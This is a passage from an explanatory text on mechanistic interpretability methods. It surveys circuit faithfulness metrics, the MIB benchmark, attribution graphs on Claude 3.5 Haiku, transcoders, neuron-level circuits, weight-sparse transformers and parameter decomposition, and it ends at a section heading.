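Faithfulness, completeness and minimality (having no unnecessary parts) can conflict. Suppose heads A and B can each produce the right answer without the other:

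| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No, because B still gives the answer when A is ablated | Yes |
| B alone | Yes | No, because A still gives the answer when B is ablated | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Not if each head is removed separately |

If two heads could do the same job, ACDC would remove the connection of whichever head it tested first, because the other could take over, and would then have to keep the second head's connection. Wang and colleagues' minimality test would not reject a circuit for including both, because it measures each head's contribution after removing suitable other heads.

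Researchers have also scored search methods by how much their circuits overlap with ones found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap can also mislead when researchers compare circuits for different tasks. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

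### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model, including what to remove, what to replace it with and at which token positions. Seven earlier projects had each used a different combination. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to these choices can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score.

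One choice in scoring a circuit is whether to ablate the nodes or the edges outside it. In the earlier path-patching example, head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and 2 more through head B. Suppose the proposed circuit contains only the path from A through B to the output. Ablating every node outside the circuit leaves A's direct connection to the output in place, because A is in the circuit, so the circuit recovers all 3 points. Ablating every edge outside the circuit removes that connection, and the circuit recovers only 2 points, or 67%. Edge ablation is the closer test of the proposed explanation, which doesn't include the direct connection. Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but measured its faithfulness by ablating nodes.

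The score also depends on what replaces the output of components outside the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 4, and a head outside the circuit contributes 1 to it. The head contributes 0 on average and −1 on the corrupted prompt. Replacing its output with the average leaves a logit difference of 3, or 75% of the original. Replacing it with the output from the corrupted prompt leaves 2, or 50%, because the head now pushes towards the wrong answer. Both scores are valid. Using the average removes the head's contribution on the original prompt, while using the corrupted prompt also adds information about a different answer.

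Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so the best circuit under one kind of ablation may not be the best under another. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they ablated the rest of the model. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) add that it's circular to validate a circuit with the same ablation experiments that found it.

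### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fairer by using the same prompts, corrupted prompts and scores for every method. Their benchmark has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

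In the first of the benchmark's two tracks, each method must find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One score averages the circuits' faithfulness over all sizes and rewards methods for finding components that help performance. The other averages how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, so it also rewards methods for finding components that hurt performance. The table gives some results for the second score, where 0 is best.

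| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
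| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both scores. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they could only run it on fewer examples, and partly because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't always predict the effect of removing them together.

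A good score is weak evidence about the small circuits that people could hope to understand. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with less than 3% of the connections and everything with more, the average distance from 1 would still be only about 0.03. This may be why EAP scores so well on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, even though Hanna and colleagues found that it levelled off at 60% there. They looked mainly at circuits with up to about 3% of the connections.

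The second track tests whether a method can locate a variable in a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable might be the digit carried from the units to the tens, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a researcher copies the part of the activation that represents this digit from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to make such exchanges work. For the carried digit in Llama, exchanges along these directions gave the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers, compared with 47% for selected coordinates of the activation and 38% for SAE features. In general, SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates. Because even DAS had a modest score, it remains unclear whether Llama carries digits the way people do.

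*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes later entries. Combining several search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both improved the circuits. In the second track, the largest improvements came from non-linear methods for locating variables. These methods need extra checks for the same reason powerful probes do.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

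In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour equally well, and many algorithms that fitted it.

The two heads that can each produce the right answer show how there can be several faithful circuits. A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Suppose a network has to decide whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network computes

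output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

This gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. One could describe the algorithm as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as counting the active inputs and subtracting 2 if there are two. Both descriptions assign a role to each neuron and give the right answer for every input.

One reply is that faithfulness alone is too weak a test. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique", although they admit that completeness is hard to measure. Requiring completeness as well would resolve the case of the two heads, since only the circuit with both is complete, but it wouldn't settle what the neurons in the second example compute.

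Another is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it correctly predicts the model's behaviour and how interventions will change it. That is reasonable for correcting a particular behaviour, but less reassuring for ruling out a dangerous mechanism, because finding a faithful circuit without that mechanism doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to language models. A network with two on-or-off inputs has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit them all. A language model can be tested on far more varied text, but it also has vastly more candidate circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues restarted edge pruning from different random masks and got circuits of similar size and faithfulness, though these may have contained different connections. They also warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit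 can misrepresent the full model's computation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate and studies its variance. Researchers can repeat a search with different prompts, random seeds and ablations, and place more trust in connections that keep reappearing. Unless they have ruled out the alternatives, they should claim to have found a circuit sufficient for a task under a particular ablation, rather than "the" circuit.

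When several circuits remain, researchers can look for an experiment whose result would depend on which circuit the model uses. In the two-head example, ablating head A would stop the model from answering correctly if it used only A, but not if it could also use B.

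## Attribution graphs: circuits made of features

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs is hard to interpret when each component does many unrelated jobs. SAE features usually have narrower meanings, so researchers began to build circuits from features instead.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each activation equals the sum of its active SAE features, a constant, and an error term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because this sum is exact, the researchers could treat features and error terms as components of the model and search over them as others had searched over attention heads.

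"Sparse Feature Circuits" (Marks et al., 2024) used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly the model preferred "is" or "are". For each feature and error term, it used integrated gradients to estimate how much this preference would change if the value from one prompt were patched into the other. It kept those with effects above a threshold, then chose the connections between them in a similar way.

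On four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When the same search was run over neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat favours the features because some of the nodes are error terms, each of which is a whole vector that may contain many unknown features. Removing the residual stream's error terms badly disrupted the model.

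Some of the circuits were small enough for people to read. To continue "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match its verb to "athlete" and ignore "managers". In a circuit of 86 nodes, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" and help move this information to the end of the clause. But this small circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it failed to reproduce most of the model's performance.

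Marks and colleagues also used features to correct a biased classifier. It had learned to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, and it was right only 61.9% of the time on balanced data. A person read the features the classifier relied on and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% with some retraining, and neither step required balanced data.

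### Transcoders

SAE features are harder to connect when there is an MLP between them. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the coefficients of two earlier features. Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron if b is 0, but raises its activation from 0 to 1 if b is 1. So the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the input, and a real feature may act through thousands of neurons like this one.

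*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) deals with this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same structure and kind of loss as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is therefore

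earlier feature's activation × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

If the decoder vector is (1, 0.5) and the encoder vector is (0.4, 0.2), the dot product is 0.5. An activation of 4 then contributes 2, and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a fixed weight, like the weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

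A researcher can use such weights to guess what a feature means without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token's embedding would contribute to the feature's activation. The largest contributions came from fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Transcoders therefore seem to make connections easier to calculate without making the features harder to interpret.

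A serious drawback of the fixed weights is that many pairs of features have a large weight between them by accident, even though they are never active on the same text. This happens because millions of features share the residual stream. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the strongest weights on a feature for naming games connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. They therefore mostly traced one prompt at a time, which removes connections from features that aren't active on that prompt.

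### Replacing the MLPs

Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, which produces long chains of similar transcoder features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. They replaced such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For example, the reconstructed MLP output at layer 3 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

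This reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1. On an example about capitals, it cut the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides any step-by-step amplification in the original model.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a smaller one for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100 processor, and one for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours.

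Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

The stand-in model's predictions differ from the original model's half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it separately for each prompt. First, they add back the reconstruction errors. If an MLP's output is (3, 1) and the features reconstruct (2.5, 1.2), an error node adds the difference, (0.5, −0.2). They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model used. A head that gave an earlier token 30% of its attention then copies 0.3 times that token's value, whatever else changes.

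After these adjustments, the activations and logits exactly match the original model's. The error nodes would guarantee this match even for a useless transcoder, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the computation. Researchers make the adjustments so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear for that prompt, which lets them calculate it exactly.

### From a prompt to a readable graph

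The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The weight covers every direct route, including those through frozen attention heads. Here is an invented example of the edges into a feature that promotes the answer "Austin":

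| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Capital" feature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Error node | | | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

The feature has a threshold because the transcoder uses JumpReLU. If the threshold is 1, a total of 2.5 makes the feature active. We can also predict from the table that removing the "Texas" feature would lower the total to 0.5 and switch this feature off.

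A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide each one by their sum. In the table, "Texas" gets 2.0/3.3, or 61%. If the "Austin" feature supplies half of the input to the output token, the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.61 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30. Adding up all paths gives each node's total influence on the output, and they drop the least influential nodes until about 80% of the influence remains. In one example, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 when they kept 95%.

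Researchers then group similar features by hand. To complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the 18-layer model used three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers treated the three as one group. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

Finally, they test the graph by changing groups of features in the original model. Sawant and Krejčí used their sentence about Michael Jordan only as a teaching example, but Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path led from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and another led from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but affected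 the other group much less, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

These tests are weaker than they look. The method holds MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so some direct effects in the graph are bound to appear. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer. They suspect each intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

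### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas promoting features for Texas. The Texas features then combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that doesn't depend on identifying the state.

Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the activation of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

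The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the intermediate step than the inhibition experiments, because disrupting the model alone would be unlikely to produce the right capital of a different state. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fitted the circuit less naturally.

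### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, which is possible in principle because the model writes one token at a time.

Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparison phrases such as "like a" in the middle of the line.

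Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line suited to "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, the same kind of intervention at any other token did not change the final word.

This is strong evidence of planning in these poems, because the whole line changed to suit its last word. It doesn't show that Claude always plans, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had missed the features.

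### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, several paths operate in parallel. In one, which estimates the size of the answer, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In another, which works out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The model combines the estimate with the last digit to produce 95.

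The intermediate features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how a transcoder feature works. Before its threshold, a feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second. Writing p(1, 4) for the total on 1 + 4, it follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive. With a threshold of zero, the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single step therefore can't detect every sum of 5 without also detecting other sums, so the model first needs features for particular combinations.

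Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph seems right about the separate paths, but it doesn't fully predict the effect of disturbing one.

The digit features also worked outside ordinary sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 + 9 helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, which is the volume number added to the year before the journal was founded, 1959. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

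When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. A model can therefore be wrong about how it did arithmetic even when its answer is right.

### Declining to answer about unknown people

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which promote saying that it can't answer. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model can answer when asked about someone like Michael Jordan. The "can't answer" features can stay active when the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin.

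This suggests one way a model could make things up. If something suppresses these features, the model might answer a question even when it doesn't have the answer. To explain a particular mistake, a researcher would have to find out what suppressed the features.

An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so it doesn't show which ones were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This requires knowing what to compare, so it loses one of the method's main advantages, which is that it can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

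### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so another team might have reported a different share. Their published cases come from these successes, and even those graphs describe only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and compared its actual effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and in the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over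 further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains.

Outside researchers can now trace graphs on an open model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, with about 2.5 million features, through the website Neuronpedia. To help identify the features in a graph, a language model writes four or five variations on the prompt that keep its structure but change its subject. This shows that other people can use the method, but it doesn't confirm the findings about Haiku. The best independent support for the Dallas circuit comes from work that doesn't use transcoders.

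### What frozen attention hides

When attention is frozen, an attribution graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that token, which can be the most interesting part of the computation. For example, if a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", an induction head copies "Sally". The graph connects the two occurrences of "Sally" but doesn't show why the head attended to the first one, though researchers already knew the reason in this case.

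Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Claude correctly answered "B", the graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model identified B as correct. Through further manual analysis, the researchers found three features that activate on correct options, and interventions showed that these features mattered. The researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

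To fix this, Ameisen and colleagues proposed in 2025 to attribute the attention score itself. The query and the key are each approximately a sum of contributions from features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features, such as a query feature for "looking for the correct option" with a key feature for "correct option". With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also carry out a function together, in which case the terms for any one of them could be misleading.

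Later that year, in preliminary notes from Anthropic, Chris Olah revisited the company's 2021 framework for transformer circuits in terms of features. Pairwise attribution follows naturally from the mathematics of attention, but researchers still have to reduce the pairs to something people can read.

### What the error nodes hide

An error node has edges leading out but none leading in, so tracing stops there. In one prompt, a user tried to get malware from Claude by scrambling the capitals and spelling of the request. Claude refused, but nearly all the important nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This kind of failure is worrying for safety work because an explanation would be most useful for unusual inputs.

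Larger transcoders reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Replacing the separate transcoders for each layer with a single cross-layer one helped more. On one prompt, the share of influence that could be traced from the output back to the input through features alone rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

Attribution graphs also rely on the assumption that the same features stay active after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) tested this assumption on TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. In five pairs of public SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

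Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 6, 2.1 and 2. Their coefficients are then 6, 2.1 and 0. If an intervention lowers the second score to 1.8, the third feature replaces the second, and the coefficients become 6, 0 and 2. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts 6, 1.8 and 0. This prediction misses nearly all of the change in the coefficients, even though it is based on the correct scores.

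Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score, including those of inactive features, then selects the top features again. In the example, this gives the exact answer. In a real model, the predicted scores are approximate, but on one Pythia-70M pair the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

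However, Li found that the corrected coefficients predicted the model's choice of verb on the same pair worse than the standard graph's coefficients did. The features that switch on or off change the reconstructed activation more than the model's real activation changes. This suggests that some of the switching comes from the SAE's cutoff and has little to do with the model's computation, as with the features that disappeared when someone paraphrased a text.

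For the numbers of interventions that Li timed, the margin graph was also slower than rerunning the model, which gives the exact answer. It is therefore more useful for understanding the errors of attribution graphs than for replacing them. The share of the change that comes from features switching on or off depends on the type of SAE. It was only 5% in a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients rise gradually from zero. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder uses JumpReLU, in which coefficients can jump, but its features don't compete for a fixed number of places, so Li's figures may not apply to it.

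### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the original model. They seemed a poor choice after Marks and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this difference was mostly due to two choices in the method.

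The first was which values counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP's hidden layer, where the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. On the same subject-verb sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second was how to estimate each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function as constants while it computes gradients. It needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP also halves the gradient when a neuron multiplies two numbers, to avoid double counting. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but multiplying each number by its unhalved gradient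 and adding the products gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each task and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did about as well as SAE features in circuits of the same size. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. The final scores came from ablations in the original model, so they don't depend on the accuracy of RelP's approximations.

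Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for chat. Their search found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not change it. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

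This replication is valuable because it used a different model and a different way of dividing the model into parts. Both methods are unlikely to have produced the same intermediate step by accident. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and they set aside most of the neurons their search found.

Small circuits also don't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could still be faithful. Showing that takes evidence like Cammarata's audit. The results do show that a new kind of feature should have to outperform hidden-layer neurons to be worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did better than neurons, but they tested neurons only after setting weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team didn't try the simpler comparison of tracing through all the neurons.

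A circuit of several hundred neurons is still too large for most people to interpret, and the connections are even more numerous. It took about 100,000 connections to explain just over 80% of performance on the verb task. *ADAG* (2026), from the same team, tries to automate the interpretation. It sorts neurons into 64 groups by what activates them and what they contribute to, and a language model then describes each group. In the Dallas example, this replaces manual grouping by a person who already expects to find "Texas".

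## Taking apart the weights instead of the activations

SAEs and attribution graphs describe the activations a model produces on particular inputs. As Goodfire points out, reading these activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them, which depend on the weights.

Transcoders only partly help, because they replace an MLP with a wider network that has different weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this makes it hard to edit the original weights precisely or to predict how the model will behave on a different kind of text.

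But the weights of an ordinary transformer are hard to interpret one at a time, because nearly every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. Researchers have tried training networks with far fewer connections, and splitting the weights of ordinary networks into simpler parts.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many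 coordinates.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They froze all the other nodes at their average activations. Each node is a single neuron, a single coordinate of a query, key or value, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

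One task is to close a string in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, a "detector" neuron in the first MLP has a positive activation for either kind of mark. A "type" neuron has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the detector's activation as its key and the type neuron's activation as its value.
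3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark. It copies the type, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. Softmax then gives the mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for every other token, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

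The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand it from the weights alone, without choosing the task first.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another task is to close a list with "]" or, if it is inside another list, with "]]". One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head promotes "]]" if the average is high enough.

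This suggests a way to fool the model. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model mistake the flat list for a nested one. Longer lists also fooled ordinary dense models of similar ability.

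These predictions are good evidence for the explanation because they concern the full model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. But the circuit is more complicated than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other nodes with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

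### Circuit size and cost

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other roles. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a public tool for browsing one of these models, which they say nobody has fully validated. One of the model's neurons activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". A neuron can therefore still have a different role at each end of its range,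 which is why Cammarata counted neuron poles separately.

Lin and colleagues also describe how Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim try to explain single weights. The two set one weight to zero, look for the texts on which this changes the output most, and aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

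The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the best dense ones.

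They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and each MLP. Part of the training was to start a run in one model, finish it in the other, and make its predictions match the dense model's.

They then gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of mark and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the bridges match some directions in the two models, but the dense model could still compute its answers differently.

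### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. Suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1), and changing any of the four weights would change both outputs. But it is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

- A, with the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)
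- B, with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

On the input (1, 1), B produces (0, 0), so we can remove B without changing the output. On (1, −1), we can likewise remove A. If most inputs lie along one of these two directions, A and B describe the computation better than the four separate weights do.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to all of a network's weights at once. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats the weights as one long vector and learns a set of components that add up to it. A component can include weights from several neurons, heads or layers. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue might be spread across the network, but a single component could contain all of them. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the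 fact.

APD has three training objectives:

- **Faithfulness:** the components should add up to the original weights. (This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.)
- **Minimality:** on each input, the few components with the largest estimated effects should reproduce the network's output without the others.
- **Simplicity:** each component should involve as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

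The researchers tested APD on three tiny networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew. In the toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature. In a network that was supposed to compute more functions than it had neurons, and in a version with more layers, it found components for the individual functions. The researchers reported only small errors in all three cases.

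The evidence from the second network now looks weaker, because Bhagat and colleagues' results suggest that the network may not compute all those functions separately. If so, APD gave the answer its developers expected, but that answer may not describe how the network works.

### Random masks

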